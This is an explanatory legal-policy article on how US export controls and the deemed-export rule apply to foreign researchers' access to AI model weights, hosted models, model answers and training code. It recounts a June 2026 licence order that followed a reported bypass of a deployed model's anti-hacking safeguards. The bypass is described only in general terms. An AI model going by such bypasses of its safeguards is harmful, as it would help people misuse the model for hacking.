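# Nationality restrictions and export controls on foreign researchers' access to frontier AI models

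## How can sharing information inside the United States count as an export?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. In the United States, they also apply to some exchanges entirely inside the country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. Chip makers, aerospace firms, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article on what the rule means for AI companies.

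In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the main export rules for civilian technology, told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including those it employed. BIS lifted the requirement on June 30. Officials had written the rules behind the order for machine tools, blueprints and source code.

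### What the rules cover and when an exporter needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern products with civilian uses, many of which also have military uses. The regulations apply to "items", which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines as commodities, software and technology. Commodities are physical goods. Technology is the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether it is in a drawing, a process recipe or an expert's head.

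Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to everything in the United States, to everything of US origin wherever it is, and to some foreign products that contain US parts or are made with US tools. They do not cover published information, patents, the content of university catalogue courses, or the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists intend to publish freely.

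An item within scope may still not need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether it does depends mainly on what the item is and where it is going. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List with ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each divided into five groups, lettered A to E. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers; group B is production equipment, group D is software and group E is technology. So 3B001 is a control number for chip-making equipment, and 3E001 is one for electronics technology. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile proliferation, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. The same drawings may need a licence for one country but not for another. Some exports need a licence because of the customer or the intended use, whatever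 the country, and some that need one under the chart qualify for an exception. Items within scope but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer needs a licence before sharing the technology if sending it to that country would require one and no exception applies. The rule also covers source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Texas a compiled program without a licence, even if it would need one to send the program to the employee's home country.

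### What counts as a release

An export does not require the transfer of a physical item. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology or source code is released when an inspection reveals it to a foreign person, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing. A factory tour, phone call, email or training session can count as a release.

An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule behind today's wording, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily convey how to build it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. A foreign employee whose badge opens a laboratory has therefore not legally received any technology until they see it. BIS applied the same principle to passwords.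 A person who uses a password to take technology from a database, or who hacks into it, causes the release, and the company that stored the data does not unless it conspired with the intruder or knew what would happen. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release is as liable as if they had handed over the technology itself.

Operating a machine is the harder case, because many foreign students work in laboratories with controlled equipment. The EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) confirmed that information must cover all six activities to count as controlled "use" technology. The reasoning goes back to the Cold War, when Western governments feared that an Eastern Bloc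 country would rebuild a machine from what its engineers had learned about it. Someone who had mastered all six activities might be able to do that, but learning only to run the machine would not be enough. Teaching someone to operate a machine can still be controlled, since some entries on the control list name single activities and the lesson can disclose design details.

### Who is a foreign person, and which country counts

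Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. Foreign companies and governments are also foreign persons. Visa holders remain foreign persons however long they have worked in the country. People with green cards, which show permanent residence, are not foreign persons, so sharing technology with them inside the United States is not an export. Because the definition depends on current legal status, a Chinese citizen with a green card may see technology that a French colleague on a work visa may need a licence to see.

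For everyone else, the employer has to know which country the release counts as an export to. Under section 734.13(b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, that is "the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency".

For example, a chip engineer was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa. Her employer wants to show her process drawings that fall under 3E001. She is a foreign person because she has no US citizenship, green card or asylum, and showing her the drawings would be a release. Because her most recent citizenship is Canadian, the employer may show her the drawings if it could send them to Canada without a licence, as it could with most listed technology. If a colleague holds only Chinese citizenship, the employer needs a licence to show him the drawings if it would need one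 to send them to China, which is much more often the case.

In most complicated cases, the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence decides which country counts. The FAQs of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, who counts as British for this purpose in Britain, on a visit to Germany and in the United States. If he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, he still counts as British because that citizenship came later. By the same logic, a Canadian who later took up permanent residence in China would count as Chinese. Where someone's status is unclear, BIS will weigh family, professional, financial and employment ties. If a researcher is on sabbatical from an organisation on BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that face special licence requirements, BIS treats a release to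 the researcher as a release to that organisation.

The test is easy to apply when it depends on a passport, but harder when it depends on permanent residence. Before the 2016 rule, four commenters told BIS that it was hard to tell who counts as a permanent resident under another country's system. BIS agreed that these comments had merit but kept the wording because changing it would have required a new proposal.

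### The attempt to count country of birth

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that people from countries of concern, such as a Chinese-born Canadian, could reach controlled technology without scrutiny by acquiring a friendlier nationality. The Inspector General recommended that the licence requirement follow a person's country of birth. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comment on the idea in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005), giving the example of an Iranian who settles in Canada and whom the rules then treat as Canadian. The same notice proposed changing the "and" in the definition of "use" to "or", which would have made simply operating a controlled instrument enough to require a licence.

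BIS received 311 comments, many of them from the 88 academic institutions that responded. Almost all the comments on the country-of-birth proposal opposed it. Universities warned that foreign students and scientists would conclude that the United States did not want them. Companies pointed out that asking employees where they were born could break anti-discrimination and privacy laws at home and abroad. Others objected that the Inspector General's report contained no finding that anyone had illegally passed controlled "use" technology to a foreign national in a university, a federal laboratory or a company. That objection was fair but limited, because the report identified people whom nobody had to screen and so could hardly have shown what they did with the access.

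The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew both ideas in May 2006. It explained that citizenship is a choice, and that the existing test recognises "declarative assertion of affiliation over the mere geographical circumstances of birth".

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee soon reopened the question in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), delivered that December. BIS had set up the committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. According to Export Law Blog's *Toothbrushes and Diamonds*, the committee recommended considering a person's country of birth, earlier countries of residence, current citizenship and activities together, to get a fuller view of "probable loyalties". BIS also asked the public about this in its *Request for Public Comments on Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008), but it did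 not adopt the broader test. In 2016 it wrote the most recent citizenship or permanent residency into the regulation, citing its 2006 decision.

### How the ITAR differ

The State Department runs a separate, stricter set of rules for weapons and military technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship" and to any country where the person holds permanent residency. In February 2022, the law firm Wilson Sonsini gave the example of a Haitian who becomes Canadian. A release to that person counts as an export only to Canada under the EAR, but to both Haiti and Canada under the ITAR.

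| Person working in California | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Chinese citizen with later permanent residence in Canada, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | None |

This is serious for the engineer in the earlier example because the ITAR include a policy of denying licences for China. The State Department (2022) proposed to stop counting citizenships that a person no longer holds, having concluded from experience that the provision was unnecessary. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, reported that the change was still only planned in September 2025. Under the proposal, someone who kept the earlier citizenship would still count under both citizenships.

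The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping or training a foreign person to design, make or use a weapon. The EAR do not control services as such, apart from a few provisions on matters such as missiles and biological and chemical weapons. They mostly do not apply to a company that provides a service to a foreign customer without handing over a controlled item.

### Why an AI model fits these rules badly

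A modern AI model consists of a large table of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. An expensive training process adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Companies with the most capable models therefore usually keep the weights on their own computers and sell remote access through a website or a programming interface (API), which gives users only the model's outputs.

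Weights do not closely resemble anything in the deemed-export rule. *Above EAR99*, a guide for Berkeley Lab staff, gives the EAR definition of source code as "a convenient expression of one or more processes", which another program can convert into something a machine runs. Weights fit this definition poorly because a person who reads them learns almost nothing. They also fit poorly under "technology", which covers the knowledge needed to make or use a product, because they are closer to being the product itself. A blueprint is dangerous because a skilled reader can build from it, whereas a file of weights only has to be copied. BIS nevertheless placed weights in the technology group of its control list in a January 2025 rule, which it never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

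Someone who uses a model remotely gets most of what makes it valuable without receiving the weights or source code. The user also does not learn how to build the model, which was the danger that the Cold War reasoning about "use" addressed. On a traditional reading, remote access resembles a service, and the EAR mostly do not regulate services.

A model that explains how to make a controlled product may release controlled technology to the person who asked, even if the model itself is not controlled. Just Security says this is likely to happen in safety evaluations, because testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking. A company can classify a drawing before anyone opens it, but a model's answer does not exist until an employee asks the question, so the company cannot classify it in advance and may not know whether it will fall under the EAR or the ITAR.

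## Do export controls cover an AI model, its weights or access to it?

The answer depends on whether the researcher receives published weights, private weights, remote access to a running model, the model's answers, or unpublished training methods and code. As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List names AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that using software on someone else's computer is not an export, though it took the opposite view in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

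### Published weights

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover models whose weights anyone can download, because, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, they do not apply to published technology or software. Under section 734.7, publishing means making something available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A Chinese student in Ohio may therefore download an open-weight model, and her American professor may send her a copy, without a licence. If a developer sends weights only to applicants it has approved and forbids them to share the files, the weights remain unpublished however many people have them.

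BIS considered controlling open weights and decided against it. In its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule on chips and models, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the agency found that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". It said the beneficiaries included small research groups that study model safety and defences against cyberattacks, and that governments and independent researchers can examine an open model for dangers themselves. BIS based the exemption on its assessment of the models of early 2025 and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

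Another, practical reason is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the national-security law site Lawfare. A licence requirement cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so it would have an effect only if it stopped the developer from publishing.

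### Unpublished weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first US regulation to put model weights on the control list. BIS reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. The architecture and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons. Weights are files that anyone can copy, so a single leak could be permanent.

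The rule created control number 4E091, which covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value it learns in training, if the training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS used computation as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together and because developers set a computing budget before training. It accepted that better measures might emerge. Computation used for later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but computation used to collect and prepare data did not. BIS did not control models trained with less computation because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

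The entry also excluded published weights and models made by training them further, as long as the extra training stayed under a ceiling of at least 2 × 10^25 operations. It excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight model too, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved.

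Exporters needed a licence to send weights within 4E091 to any country, including close allies. A licence exception removed most of this burden for companies headquartered in the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan or the United Kingdom. These companies could receive weights in those places. They could also store them in most other countries if they met security conditions, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For companies based anywhere else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, BIS would refuse a licence by default. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad using chips controlled by the EAR.

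### How the rule treated foreign staff

BIS placed weights in the technology group, which brought them within the deemed-export rule. The worldwide licence requirement would then have applied to Canadian and British engineers at US companies as well as Chinese engineers, so BIS wrote an exemption. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archive copy of the regulation, reproduces section 742.6(a)(13), which exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of entities that were headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in the United States or another favoured country. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, in which a company abroad shares US technology with an employee from a third country.

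The licence requirement for these employees depended on where the employer had its headquarters. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US or Japanese AI company could have worked with the company's most advanced weights without a licence. If she had done the same job at the Californian subsidiary of an Indian company, her employer would have needed a licence to show her weights covered by 4E091.

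The binding text of the exemption covered only permanent regular employees, although BIS's introduction to the rule referred more broadly to "persons employed" by such entities. A visiting academic, a student without a job contract or an outside safety tester would have had trouble qualifying.

The security conditions for weights stored abroad also did not exclude people for their citizenship alone. According to the text in AGORA, a data centre using the licence exception had to vet anyone with unescorted access. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or for organisations on certain US blacklists. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those places needed extra vetting of their continuing ties. The most detailed rule that the US government has written about model weights thus allowed leading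 AI companies to let foreign nationals work on their most sensitive files, whereas the June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied to foreign employees as well.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply, but no company ever had to follow the controls on weights. On May 13, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, connects BIS's decision to protests from industry and US allies.

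BIS took another eighteen months to remove the text. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which rules BIS still enforced. BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance dated May 31, 2026 that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry for weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations but unenforced when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June. On November 19, 2026, BIS deleted it and most of the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.

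Unpublished weights now fall into the residual category EAR99 unless another entry covers them. Exporters still need a licence to send them to embargoed countries or customers on the Entity List, or for certain military or weapons uses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026.

The deletion also reopened the question of whether weights are technology, which the deemed-export rule covers, or closer to object code, which it does not. The difference seldom matters while weights are classified as EAR99, but it would matter again if BIS restored a control without saying how it applies to employees.

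### Remote access to a model

BIS worked out its position on remote access in advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions about how the rules apply to a particular case.

In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer a commodity, software or technology. In a January 2011 opinion, BIS held that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data its customers store, so it does not make a deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff can see that data. Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014. It adds that, in several opinions, BIS found no export when foreign users ran commercial or dual-use software on a US server, provided they could not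 download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Access to a hosted AI model fits this description well, because the user never receives the weights or the program. By the opinions' reasoning, a French researcher who uses a US model receives no export in Paris and no deemed export in Boston. But the opinions are less secure than a regulation, because BIS wrote them about ordinary software and can change its position, and the June 2026 letter rested on the opposite reading. Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, described the novelty as applying rules designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that anyone can use at any time.

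One argument for treating access as an export is that it allows distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A user who collects enough answers may be able to build a model with some of the original's abilities, so access could give away part of what the weights contain. The deemed-export rule, however, excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release.

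The analogy is persuasive for foreign researchers inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The stronger argument for those users is that the developer does not send them the program.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2024, would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, to remote access, according to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The government could then limit foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud computing. The bill suggests that its sponsors doubted BIS already had this power, though legislators also write bills to confirm powers that an agency claims. Even under the bill, BIS would need a control covering the item in question, and no entry on the control list has named AI models since November.

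### The November 2026 rule on remote computing power

The interim final rule that deleted 4E091 also addressed remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments.

The rule's new section 744.24 attaches a condition to the hardware and does not declare remote access to be an export. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies to someone who already has the chips abroad and later starts using them this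 way. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. The main threshold at which BIS controls a single chip is 4,800 units, so the limit equals 2,500 chips at that threshold, or far fewer of the newest chips. Data centres that work as one system count together. A small academic group that rents a few dozen chips would not come near the limit by itself.

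The rule does not depend on the citizenship of the person using the chips. A Chinese citizen who rents chips for a Canadian drug company does not count as a Chinese customer, while a US citizen who rents them for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is working for a customer that does. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The rule gives no basis for barring individual foreign users from a US model.

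### A model's answers

Khawam and Schnabel argued in Just Security that a model's answer can be controlled technology, whether or not the government restricts the model's weights. They think frontier models can probably already generate technical information that falls under the EAR or, for weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

Suppose a chip engineer in California, whose only citizenship is Chinese, asks a model how to improve an etching process. If the answer repeats a textbook or a published paper, it falls outside the EAR. If the model combines public facts and her own data into an unpublished working recipe that falls under 3E001, the control number for certain electronics technology, she may have received a deemed export to China. She and the developer may not know which kind of answer she received. Khawam and Schnabel add that a model's users may be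 anonymous, which would leave the developer unsure whether the recipient is a foreign person.

The Harvard Law Review essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's similar suggestion that each answer a model gives might be "technology". This theory avoids the argument over whether access to a model counts as a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only answers that contain controlled information. It could justify filters on particular subjects, or requiring a licence for testers who deliberately draw out weapons designs, but it would not by itself justify keeping foreign researchers from using a model to debug code or summarise papers. Most control entries also cover only the information responsible for a product reaching the controlled level of performance, which excludes most general explanations.

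### Unpublished training methods and code

Training methods are closest to what the deemed-export rule was written for. An unpublished training technique is information about how to make something, and the program that carries it out is source code, so sharing either with a foreign colleague is a release. Whether the release needs a licence depends mainly on whether a control entry covers the technique or code.

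SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that AI models, algorithms and training data may be controlled as software or as technology. Control lists usually tie these categories to particular goods, such as certain chips, computers or weapons. No entry covers methods for training general-purpose language models as such. The AI Diffusion Rule did not add one, since its entry 4E091 covered only learned values. BIS observed at the time that basic architectures and supporting code are often public or easier to reproduce than weights. BIS did treat proprietary training techniques as highly sensitive in its security standards for approved data centres, according to the text in AGORA, but those standards set conditions for storing the techniques and did not require a licence to discuss them.

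The law therefore leaves a company free to share most unpublished work on language models with its foreign staff. The risk is higher for some work. A researcher who adapts a training program to an unreleased chip may receive unpublished details of the chip's design, which a control entry may cover. Code for a military system may fall under the ITAR. SIPRI notes that authorities can control unlisted items based on who will use them and for what, so code that needs no licence for a colleague at a US company may need one for a foreign military laboratory.

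### Is a control on weights a limit on free speech?

Since lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s, critics of controls on code have argued that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence before he could put an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that takes effect before anyone has spoken. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

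According to Tech Policy Press, the aftermath of these cases established that the government can control intangible code. That fairly describes practice, but the courts did not settle how far the Constitution allows such controls.

One objection to export controls on weights is that a model is information, so requiring a licence to share it makes people ask permission to communicate. A possible reply is that weights express nothing to a human reader. In *Junger*, the court protected source code because people read it, whereas nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. This reply is good but incomplete, because some researchers use software to study weights and find out how models work, and a scientist who shares weights with a colleague is taking part in scientific exchange.

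A second reply is that the government may regulate what weights do even if they have some protection as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but allowed a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at the program's function. Under this approach, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. National security would meet the first requirement, but whether a control meets the second depends on how carefully officials write it.

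The AI Diffusion Rule would have been fairly easy to defend against a free-speech challenge. It applied only above a high computing threshold, and selling a copy of secret weights to one customer looks more like commerce than speech. The rule also left developers free to publish their weights. One annex stated that nothing in it should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

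The objection is stronger against a control on privately sharing weights with a foreign colleague in the United States, who also has First Amendment rights. It would be strongest against a ban on publishing open weights, which would resemble the rule that Bernstein challenged.

Controls on a model's answers raise the First Amendment issue more directly because the answers are in ordinary language, but speech that contains controlled technical data is not automatically protected. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment argument from Chi Mak, an engineer, and upheld his conviction in a case about sending naval technical data to China. It is still unclear how courts would treat the same information if a model wrote it.

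### The five cases in December 2026

| What the researcher receives | Do the EAR control it? | When does citizenship matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No, with few exceptions | It does not |
| Unpublished weights | They are within the EAR, but no entry has named them since November 19, 2026; some destinations, customers and uses still need a licence | If weights count as technology and a licence requirement covers the person's country, or if BIS sends the company a letter |
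| Remote access to a model | Not under the advisory opinions; BIS took the opposite view in its June 2026 letter | Not under the opinions; under the letter, every foreign person needed a licence |
| A model's answers | Only answers that contain unpublished, controlled technology; the ITAR may cover answers about weapons | When the recipient is a foreign person and the answer would need a licence for that person's country |
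| Unpublished training methods or code | They are within the EAR, but no entry covers general methods for training language models | When an entry does cover the subject, such as the design of an advanced chip |

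## What happened when the US closed two AI models to foreign nationals in June 2026?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable AI model. Claude Fable 5 was the first model of this class that anyone could use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of the safeguards (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), for invited organisations. Anthropic's system passes certain Fable 5 questions about cybersecurity or biology to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. In April, the company had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. By June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing.

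Three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person. Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations among those who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before its launch. After the launch, officials learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking.

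At 5:21 pm Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence before any export of the models, including a deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

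This was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that a named activity now needs a licence. BIS does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department had sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The article described this type of letter as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

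HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the controls required a licence to send a model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

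The order did not cover green card holders, because the letter's term, "foreign person", excludes them. Press reports often described the order as a ban on everyone but US citizens. Whether an employer needs a licence for a visa holder ordinarily depends on the person's country, but the letter required one for every country, so Canadians and Russians faced the same requirement.

### Why Americans lost access as well

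The letter did not restrict use by Americans inside the United States, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. It left its other models running. The law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company said it had no technical means of blocking only foreign persons at short notice. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

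An online service can usually see roughly where a connection comes from and who pays the bill, but neither shows a user's citizenship or immigration status. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign persons in the United States. Business customers were harder still to check, because a US company with one account may have hundreds of employees on visas, and a software firm that builds a product on the model has its own users, whom Anthropic does not deal with directly. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, turning the models off was the only quick way to be certain of complying.

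Given time, Anthropic could have collected proof of status from some customers and reopened the models to them. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that the company "chose" to withdraw the models completely. This is true in that the letter did not order a complete shutdown, but it overstates the options the company had on the evening it received the letter.

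Anthropic knew its own employees' immigration status, so it could apply the rule to them directly. American employees needed no licence, but The National (2026) reported that employees in the United States on work visas were not allowed to use the models. The German broadcaster DW, citing the New York Times, reported that the order could also shut out Anthropic staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

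The legal case for restricting some of these employees was stronger than the case for restricting customers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, access to model weights is probably a release of technology, so the deemed-export rule could apply to an engineer who handles the files. The rule fits much less well for a customer who only receives answers. The letter did not distinguish between the two.

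Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that the same rule, applied to every company, could make it unprofitable or even illegal to develop frontier models, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. Lutnick's letter named only two finished models, and Anthropic's foreign staff could still work on others. But if a company received such a letter for each new model, many of its researchers would lose access to their own work as soon as they finished it.

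### The government's reason, and what rests on unnamed sources

Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

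Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models.

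The phone call was from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites three unnamed officials who said Jassy warned the White House about the bypass on June 11. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and Kessler declined to confirm or deny the report.

The same article gives conflicting accounts, from unnamed people, of the hours before the letter. A senior White House official said the administration had used export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat, and had never asked it to work with them. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials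 that day. Officials said he made no commitment to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it.

Albergotti, citing a single unnamed person, reported a different explanation, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) again reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

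Unlike the bypass, this explanation would account for the restriction on Mythos 5. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a reason to restrict Fable 5, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. Doubts about those users would be a reason to restrict Mythos 5, but the evidence for such doubts is thin, and the government has not made it public.

Some observers suspected the letter was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. The dispute gave some officials a motive, but nobody has published evidence that it led to the letter.

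### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but objected. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the bypass was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without it. No tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so it had tried to make each one narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring. It said that a standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

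More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the Reuters report. They are qualified to judge whether the flaws were minor, but many of them worked for companies that wanted to use the models.

Anthropic said that a government power to stop a release should come from a statute and follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts"; it did not claim that the government should have no such power. Politico reported that, according to an unnamed White House official, the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and officials considered them proof. The public cannot judge between Anthropic and the official without seeing those findings.

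### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on section 744.22 of the EAR.

Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The power suits new technologies that are not yet on any control list, but using it raises a procedural problem, because another part of section 4817 provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. The government could argue that an interim control is meant to come before a full rule, but a court would still have to decide how much of that process the government could postpone.

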